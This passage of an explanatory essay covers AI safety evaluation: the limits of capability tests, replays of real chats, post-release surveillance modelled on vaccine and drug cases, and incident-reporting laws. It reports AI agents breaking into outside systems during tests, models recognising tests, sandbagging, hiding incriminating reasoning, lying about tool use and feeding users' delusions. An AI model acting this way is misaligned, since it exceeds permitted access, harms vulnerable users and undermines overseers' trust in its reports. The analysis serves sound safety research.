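The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own study. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs (8%). This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic counted only break-ins at outside organisations and most of its tests had no internet connection.

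These events changed at least one official risk estimate. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The accidents provided evidence of how models treat real systems that belong to somebody else, which a staged scenario can't do.

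Anthropic concluded that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. It plans to monitor test runs more closely and check outside partners more strictly, and it suggests telling the model exactly which systems belong to the exercise. But a sealed network is less realistic than one with internet access, and giving a model a list of permitted targets reveals that it is in a test. Medical researchers who work with live viruses make the same trade-off, accepting a less natural experiment in exchange for a secure laboratory.

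### Lower bounds without upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. For example, if a model breaks into a network, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

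GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had taken 5% as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 14.

GPT-6 Astra is a newer, looser example. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that, in a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". In December, the AI Security Institute reported that the model had solved Zero Energy in every run that finished. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but the model's failures on the Elite challenges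 were a poor guide to how it would do against another well-secured target.

Upper bounds are even harder to establish for models that don't exist yet. Developers hope that a less dangerous precursor ability will appear first and give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be too short to notice between tests, or that both abilities may arrive together. In hacking, the precursor did come first. A model beat the weakly defended range in April, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the strongly defended one in tests from 10 to 13 November. But the first result did not show how soon the second would follow. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". The gap between the two results was seven months, only two months longer than it took to build the range.

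Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to obtain an upper bound on a model's inclination to do harm. A staged opportunity to do harm, which they call a honeypot, can expose a misaligned model that acts on it. But a model that doesn't act may still be misaligned, because it may have detected the test.

### The case for well-elicited tests

Barnett and Thiergart describe conditions under which a test could be enough to rule out misuse of an existing model. The testers would have to be better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses and at *elicitation*, which means getting the model to show its full ability. If such testers couldn't do anything dangerous with the model, attackers shouldn't be able to either.

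A developer can make these tests more informative by giving its testers advantages that attackers lack. Testers can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task. Members of the public get only the finished product, which the developer monitors. The advantage disappears if anyone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, so the test's value depends partly on the developer's computer security. Testers can probably outdo an amateur, but they may not outdo a state with its own experts and secret methods.

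When testers try and fail to get a model to show an ability, how much the failure proves depends on how often they would have succeeded if the model had the ability. The same is true of an audit that finds no hidden fault. Barnett and Thiergart are right that even a skilled team's failure does not set a strict upper bound on a model's abilities, but it is still useful evidence for regulators, as are drug trials, which do not set a strict upper bound on harm either.

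The weak point is that nobody knows how often the testers succeed. Researchers can try to measure this by hiding a known ability in a model and checking whether testers recover it, as in an auditing game. This works for abilities that people already understand, but if a model has discovered a kind of attack that no human knows, the testers have no examples to train it on and no reason to look for it.

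The case is also much weaker for a model that acts on its own. Testers who study misuse have to match what other people could get the model to do. If the model has aims of its own, testers would have to get it to show everything it could do in pursuit of them, and it might deliberately do badly in the test.

### Declaring the assumptions

A good test result is only as strong as the assumptions behind it, so *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend those assumptions. Outside experts would review the defence. Development would have to stop if a test revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify its assumptions well enough. The paper lists three assumptions for existing models. The last column applies them to a developer who wanted to use a failure on Zero Energy as evidence that a model is safe.

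| Assumption | What must be true | Difficulty with a failure on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete threat modelling | Testers have considered every way the model could cause harm | It covers an attack on one type of company network |
| Valid substitute task | A model that fails the test would also fail at the real thing | Many real networks are easier to enter |
| Adequate elicitation | Testers got as much from the model as an attacker could | Better supporting software might turn failure into success |

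The second assumption requires that a model could not succeed in reality without being able to pass the test. A test that merely resembles the danger is not enough, because the model might have an easier route that avoids the skill being tested. Passing a very hard test is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing it does little to show that the model is safe. To support a claim of safety, a developer needs an easy test that the model still can't pass.

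Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that the precursor abilities must come first, that the gap is long enough, and that the developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable. Barnett and Thiergart think that enough work might justify some assumptions about misuse, but that nobody can currently justify the central ones about autonomous models.

Current practice has moved part of the way towards their position. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that its early tests "cannot rule out" this level, so it strengthened its safeguards and security without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Four months later, the AI Security Institute said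 its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

This way of deciding suits evidence that provides only lower bounds, because it makes doubt a reason for precautions. OpenAI responded to the doubt by adding protections and went ahead with the release, whereas Barnett and Thiergart, in *Declare and Justify*, would have development stop until the developer could justify its assumptions.

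Applied strictly, their rule would halt work on the most capable models now, since they hold that nobody can meet its demands for autonomous systems. Few governments are likely to accept that. But the duty to publish could be adopted on its own and would add little work. Developers would have to measure how far their good results depend on the model not recognising a test, and cheema could not find that figure in the system card for Mythos 5.2.

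## Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from a real conversation. In a *replay evaluation*, they keep the opening of the conversation, have a new model write the next reply, and score that reply. The user never sees it, so a dangerous reply can't hurt anyone.

Suppose a woman tells an older chatbot that she has lost her job and, a dozen messages later, that her family would be better off without her. To test a new model, the developer cuts the conversation off after the message about her family and has the new model write the next reply. A grader, usually another language model, judges whether that reply is safe. The woman's messages are real, so the developer doesn't need a simulated user who can hint at suicidal thoughts convincingly.

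If the developer picks conversations at random, they can also use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. They can check that forecast within a few weeks.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI piloted this kind of forecast before it released GPT-5.4, using conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. In June 2026 it announced a fuller study of four releases in its GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

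1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeping everything that came before each one.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count each known kind, using fixed grading instructions. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

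The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, unsafe help with self-harm and made-up results from tools such as web search. The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

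Replay was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. For the kinds of disallowed content that the existing tests also covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in seven (54%). Part of this gap comes from three cases of extremist content, where no model had failed any of the existing tests, so the scores could not be used to predict a direction. Nine of the 13 cases came from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed in retrospect.

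Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
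| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted almost exactly that. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in eight of 11 cases, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

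Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 comparisons. A high correlation is easy to get because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the observed rates in the published figures have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users had asked. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest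 error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main suspected cause, the study's use of different software from ChatGPT's to generate replies.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is little evidence of how well the search would find rarer ones.

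For vulnerable users, the forecast's error on emotional reliance may matter more. The forecast implied a slight improvement, but the actual rate was about three times the predicted rate.

The comparison also can't reveal errors that affect the replayed and real replies equally. GPT-5 graded both sets. If it missed half of the harmful replies in each, the forecasts would look accurate even though the true rates were twice the measured ones.

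The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They revised them on 20 April, after making the replays more realistic but before looking at the real results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to those results. But only the March forecasts could have informed the release decision, and they did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods.

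### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked it to classify each as a test or as real use. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones and 99–100% of the standard evaluations as tests. It often recognised the standard evaluations from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. These appeared in 27% of runs in a set of staged tests for scheming, but in fewer than one in 5,000 real or replayed conversations. For ordinary chat, replay therefore largely avoids a problem with staged emergencies, where a model may behave well because it suspects a test.

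Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and networks that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model can't safely work on live systems, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. That model can consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. In a test on coding tasks by OpenAI staff, a judge had to pick the real version of the work over a simulated one. It picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time.

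OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The reasoning of Astra, a newer model, showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the several models that did the original work. The judge picked Astra's simulated work as real 42.6% of the time.

Astra still looked better behaved than Sol, with 34 serious violations to Sol's 73. Its advantage remained when the researchers counted only tasks where neither model had shown awareness of being tested. But that check depends on the models writing down their suspicions, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

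### Replays with public data

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of anonymised conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is not accurate enough to decide whether a model is safe to release, but an outsider could use it to notice if a company's published rates were wrong by a factor of ten. The forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' models, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT.

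### DelusionEval

A random sample contains few of the conversations that worry people most. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used transcripts from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for example by feeding delusions. The researchers selected 589 conversation histories, most of them about 20 messages long, that each showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm.

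The model under test answered each of the user's messages in turn. After each answer, the researchers went back to the original transcript, so the model's replies never affected the rest of the conversation. GPT-5.1 judged the replies, using a method that had agreed with human judgements about 78% of the time.

| | Delusional behaviour | Discouraged self-harm when relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 28.0% |
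| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, yet it behaved much better when it answered the same messages again. Moore and colleagues expected some improvement from regression to the mean, because they had selected harmful conversations. If a chatbot endorses a delusion half the time and researchers replay only the cases where it did, the endorsement rate will fall from 100% to about 50% even though the chatbot has not changed.

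They also suggest that the replay left out influences on the original replies, such as ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of earlier conversations. The rerun may have used a slightly different version of GPT-4o as well. If missing context explains much of the gap, the other models in the study may also behave worse in their apps than the results suggest. The study can't show how much of the gap is due to selection and how much to missing context. Researchers could find out by choosing histories based only on the users' messages, then comparing the original replies with those from the rerun.

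Until somebody does this, it is fairer to compare newer models with the rerun than with the original conversations. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was 71 percentage points lower than the rate in the original conversations, but only 35 points lower than GPT-4o's rate in the rerun.

GPT-5.4 also did worse with a longer conversation history. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The main results use at most 20 messages, so they probably make the model look safer than it would be in a very long conversation. The histories used to test whether models discouraged self-harm also came from only six of the 18 people.

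### What replay leaves out

The user never sees the new reply, so replay can't show whether it would have helped. If the new model had urged the woman to phone her sister, she might have done so, or she might have closed the app. The rest of the old conversation doesn't show which, because she was responding to a different reply.

Replay can also be unfair to the new model. A chatbot that would have questioned a delusion in its first reply may be tested on a conversation in which an older chatbot has already agreed with the delusion ten times. Moore and colleagues point out that the new model might never have reached that point on its own. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts when it simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary, and forecasting an average rate is different from finding out how harm builds up in one person's conversation.

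Researchers can learn a little more by changing the user's message as well. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied people who worked on a board game with an AI coach. Fully simulated participants produced conversations unlike human ones, so the researchers rewrote single messages in real conversations and replayed those. The coach's next reply changed as they had predicted, and the result held for four different models. A developer could likewise replay the woman's conversation, making her remark about her family vaguer each time, to see when the chatbot stops detecting the risk. This might test how chatbots respond to guarded users better than VERA-MH, whose simulated users were often less guarded than instructed.

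Old conversations also reflect what people used the old model for. If the new model can make purchases and the old one couldn't, replays will rarely give the new model a chance to make a bad purchase. The same problem arises when a world event or a new product changes what people ask about. OpenAI recommends using the most recent data, which helps with gradual changes but not with a completely new use.

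Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and the grader would still have to detect it.

A random sample will include few conversations from a small group, such as teenagers in crisis, so it can miss a failure even if that failure is common within the group. The developer could deliberately add more of these conversations. OpenAI does something similar when it tests its protections for under-18s on difficult examples derived from real use, but it warns that the scores do not measure how often failures occur in practice.

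### Consent and privacy

Replay exposes nobody to the new model, but it uses what people wrote in private, sometimes when they were desperate. The participants in DelusionEval had specifically agreed to this use. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), some volunteered their transcripts through a survey that an ethics board had approved. Others agreed to share them through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI.

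OpenAI relies on a much more general permission. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and Temporary Chats, had software remove identifying details, and published only overall rates. Someone who gave this permission may not have expected a message about suicide to be used in a test.

The general permission seems adequate for counting how often a model makes up search results. It is a weaker basis for replaying conversations about suicide or abuse, where a leak would do far more damage. Those conversations may also describe relatives and friends who never gave permission.

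Protecting privacy makes the results less accurate. People with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to use Temporary Chats or refuse permission, so a sample that respects their choices will contain too few of them. Relying on volunteers has a similar effect, because people who have died, or who still believe what a chatbot told them, will not report the harm.

Replacing identifying details also causes problems. For DelusionEval, eight researchers checked the histories by hand after software replaced these details. The main test stops at 20 messages, even though length affects the results, partly because the researchers could not reliably check much longer conversations. The software also inserted fictional full names, sometimes with professional titles, which may have looked odd enough in a casual chat to reveal the test.

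Consent is hardest to obtain for teenagers. A company that chose to follow the federal rules on research with children would generally need both a parent's permission and the child's assent. Asking a parent for permission to use a conversation about suicide would reveal what the child had said. The company could instead ask both of them when they set up the account, and let either withdraw later without giving a reason.

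## Surveillance after release

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because millions of people were soon talking to the released model. Medical researchers also learn some things only once a product is in use. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, and most drug trials leave out pregnant women. *Post-release surveillance* is the systematic collection and analysis of data on harms after a product's release. Investigators can study the target population itself, so they need to extrapolate much less, but some people will already have been hurt.

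### Reports, records and registries

The simplest system relies on people to report harm. In the United States, anyone can tell the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) about an illness that followed a vaccination, and manufacturers have to pass on the reports they receive. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains that these reports can give the first clue to a problem, although many of the illnesses in them have other causes.

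Regulators can't turn such reports into a rate, because they don't know how many people took the product or how many cases went unreported. *Disproportionality analysis* gets by without either number by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose a database contains the following:

| | Liver failure | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 39,800 | 40,000 |

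Liver failure makes up 5% of the reports for drug A and 0.5% of those for other drugs, a ratio of 10. Analysts would treat this as a *signal*, a possible harm worth investigating.

The ratio does not mean that drug A makes liver failure ten times as likely. If the drug also caused headaches, and patients sent in 1,600 more reports about those, liver failure would make up only 1% of the drug's reports and the ratio would fall to 2, although the risk to the liver would be the same. A news story could raise the ratio by prompting doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. *Optimizing responses to drug safety signals in pregnancy* (Mofenson, Pozniak and colleagues, 2019) adds that drug-safety databases contain duplicate reports and little information about other possible causes.

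Linked health records show how many patients received a drug and which of them later went to hospital. A health system can then compare their rate of hospital admission with that of patients who did not receive the drug, though the two groups may still differ in other ways.

A pregnancy registry enrols women who are taking a drug, ideally before anyone knows how the pregnancy will end, so bad outcomes are not over-represented. However, registries usually depend on doctors volunteering the information. By 2019 the international registry for HIV drugs had recorded only 248 pregnancies in which the woman had taken dolutegravir around conception, according to *Current perspectives on paediatric HIV management*. Three-quarters of the registry's data came from the United States and Canada, and only 7% from Africa.

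### The rotavirus vaccine

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, its first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In earlier trials of rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect and an official committee recommended watching for it.

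By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. To judge that number, investigators worked out how many cases would occur by coincidence in the week after a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the usual rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year:

1,500,000 × (1/52) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15 cases

Of the 14 reported infants vaccinated before June, 11 fell ill within a week of vaccination. That is fewer than would be expected by chance, so the count was not a sign of danger. But doctors don't report every case, and the timing was suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants reported in total fell ill between three and seven days after a dose. This was still not proof, because parents and doctors are more likely to report an illness that comes soon after a vaccination.

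Investigators then looked at the records of 9,802 vaccinated infants at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California. In the week after a dose, the rate of intussusception was 314 per 100,000 infants per year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. The higher rate was based on a single infant. After adjustment for age, the relative risk was 5.7, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had a similar rate of 292, based on three infants.

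None of this evidence was conclusive, but CDC recommended postponing vaccination in July 1999. The delay carried little risk because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. Two large investigations then found that the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose. CDC estimated one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants would have had too few extra cases to distinguish from chance.

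Withdrawal made sense in the United States, where rotavirus killed about 20 children a year and doctors could prevent most severe complications by replacing lost fluids. Worldwide, the virus killed an estimated 600,000 children a year, or roughly one in every 200 born. In many countries the vaccine's benefits might have far outweighed its risks, although it might also have worked less well there. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* notes that the withdrawal delayed global efforts against rotavirus, and that later vaccines had to go through large safety trials first. Those vaccines have caused about one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in several countries, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*.

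### The dolutegravir alarm

Dolutegravir suppresses HIV better than many older drugs and has fewer side effects. In May 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) was about to recommend it for most people with HIV, and asked for early results from Tsepamo, a study of births in Botswana. Researchers had set up the study to check whether an older drug, efavirenz, caused *neural tube defects*, serious malformations of the brain or spine.

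Among 426 babies whose mothers had been taking dolutegravir at conception, four had a neural tube defect. This rate of 0.94% was about eight times the rate among women taking other HIV drugs. Regulators in the United States and Europe issued warnings. The difference had disappeared in the 2022 results, which the HIV news service aidsmap reported in *Rate of neural tube defects is no higher on dolutegravir*. The 2019 figures in the table come from aidsmap's *Dolutegravir safety in pregnancy*.

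| Results announced | Births after dolutegravir at conception | Defects | Rate | Rate on other HIV drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% | 0.12% |
| July 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| July 2022 | 9,460 | 10 | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The totals include the four cases that raised the alarm. A fairer test leaves them out, because there would have been no alarm if the first few hundred births had gone well. Subtracting the first row from the last leaves six defects in 9,034 births, or 0.07%. *Strengthening the evidence*, a separate study in Eswatini, found a defect rate of 0.08% both among 4,902 women on dolutegravir before conception and among women without HIV.

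If the true rate was 0.1%, the chance of four or more defects in 426 births was about one in 1,000. But a surveillance system that tracks 50 drugs and 20 kinds of birth defect makes 1,000 comparisons, and about one of them should produce a result that unlikely by chance alone. Tsepamo's result deserved to be taken more seriously than most because the study was looking for neural tube defects from the start.

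Chance may not be the whole explanation either. Zash, Diseko and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Tube Defects and Major External Structural Abnormalities by Antiretroviral Treatment Regimen*, report no detectable increase in neural tube defects across more than 11,000 pregnancies, but the rate was 0.53% for babies conceived on dolutegravir in 2017 and 0.09% for those conceived later. Zash and colleagues suggest that the drug might have interacted with something present only in 2017, such as low folate levels, or that the first women to receive it differed in some unmeasured way.

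Meanwhile, many African countries had refused dolutegravir to women who might become pregnant, or required them to use contraception. Romo, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dolutegravir Uptake Affecting Females of Reproductive Age with HIV*, followed 134,672 patients in 11 countries. By March 2020, 29.4% of women aged 16 to 49 had received the drug, compared with 57.7% of men of the same age. Among people over 50, uptake differed little between the sexes.

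WHO recommended the drug for everyone in July 2019, but the gap didn't close at once. *Persistent sex disparities in access to dolutegravir‐based antiretroviral therapy* (Fonseca, Ranadive and colleagues, 2025) found that in Latin America and the Caribbean, women aged 16 to 49 already on treatment were still about 21% less likely than men to switch to dolutegravir at any given time. Among patients starting treatment for the first time, the gap had shrunk to 3%, and women controlled the virus about as well as men. Patients on dolutegravir did better in that study and in *Implementation and outcomes of dolutegravir-based first-line antiretroviral therapy for people with HIV*, which covered 59 South African clinics, so the gap probably left women worse off, though the loss is hard to measure.

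I think regulators were right to publish the warning, but many governments were wrong to turn it into a ban. Mofenson and colleagues calculate that ruling out even a threefold increase in such a rare defect takes data on at least 2,000 pregnancies, and there had been only 426. They wanted officials to weigh the possible defects against the known harm of worse HIV treatment, and women to make the choice themselves. An early count can look normal when the danger is real, as the rotavirus reports did, or alarming when the danger is absent or short-lived, as the dolutegravir result did.

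### How many chatbot users are in crisis

Chatbots have no equivalent of VAERS, but some companies publish figures from their own records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

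| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can change the results a lot. If 0.05% of users are in crisis, a detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users will flag about 0.145% of all users. That is nearly three times the true share, and most of the people flagged will not be in crisis.

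The figures describe who uses ChatGPT and do not show that ChatGPT harmed anybody. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, whatever it does. The figures are still valuable because they show how many people depend on the safeguards working.

OpenAI also estimated that a model update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the original rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% is a 65% reduction, as is one from 1% to 0.35%, but the first leaves ten times as many unsatisfactory replies. OpenAI's later study of deployment simulation published absolute rates for some kinds of misbehaviour.

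### An audit of 20,000 conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to suggest crisis services, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a helpline banner if it detects a risk.

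The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to this use. A language model screened each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had missed.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
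| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user had typed only "SH" at the very end. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user, who later left a comment thanking it. A missing helpline number is a surrogate measure of harm, and it may have been a poor one in these cases.

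Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%, but most of those conversations involved no risk. Among the 800 flagged conversations, the rate was 0.38%. Stamatis and colleagues call this a lower bound because clinicians never saw conversations that the judge had missed. The clinicians could have read a random 1,000 of the 19,200 unflagged conversations. Even if they had found no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three would have been as many as 58 missed cases among all the unflagged conversations.

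The December result does not show that Ash improved. The judge had to flag a conversation three times instead of once, which would have removed many of the borderline cases that produced the September failures.

The audit also compared real use with four published test sets, and Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates for suicide and self-harm were far higher in the tests. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Ash's highest rate on the original test questions, 11.27%, was the share of suicide-related questions it answered directly, and some of those were harmless, such as how to help a suicidal friend. Ash answered the six most dangerous questions directly only 0.17% of the time.

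The results on a second test set are more concerning. The share of Ash's replies about self-harm and suicide that were harmful rose from 0.4% to 10% when the user added that the request was for a presentation. On the other two test sets, at most about 0.1% of replies were unsafe, compared with 0.38% in real use. All four tests left out the classifier. A fair comparison would run the whole product on both test and real conversations and count the same failure in each.

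The strongest argument for the audit is that it found messages a test designer would be unlikely to think of. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. The classifier missed later messages written only in the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

### Lawsuits and the duty to report

Courts can force a company to hand over conversations and internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* quoted his conversations with ChatGPT at length and alleged that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI later replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

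Both statements could be true, so the full record matters more than either side's selection from it. A lawsuit can show how a safeguard failed, and sometimes what the company knew, but not how often such failures happen, because it starts from a death and depends on a family discovering the conversations and finding a lawyer. A settlement may also keep the evidence private. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that harmful content had sometimes got past the company's filters, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

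New laws require some developers to report incidents even if no one sues. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as ten days for a death.

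Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include injuries and deaths from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The office's first anonymised summary is due in 2027, so the public can't yet judge how well the system works.

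One teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not be a reportable incident under SB 53. It could be one under the EU Act, but only if the company suspected that its model had contributed. The break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably fall outside SB 53 too, because nobody was hurt. From July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users afterwards.

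### What is missing

Suppose 10 million Americans use a chatbot and die by suicide at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year. About 1,400 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 5% increase in risk would add 70 deaths. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 37 in either direction, so investigators would struggle to detect the increase even if they had a record of every death. In practice they would hear about a few cases from newspapers and courts, and could not tell which ones the chatbot had caused.

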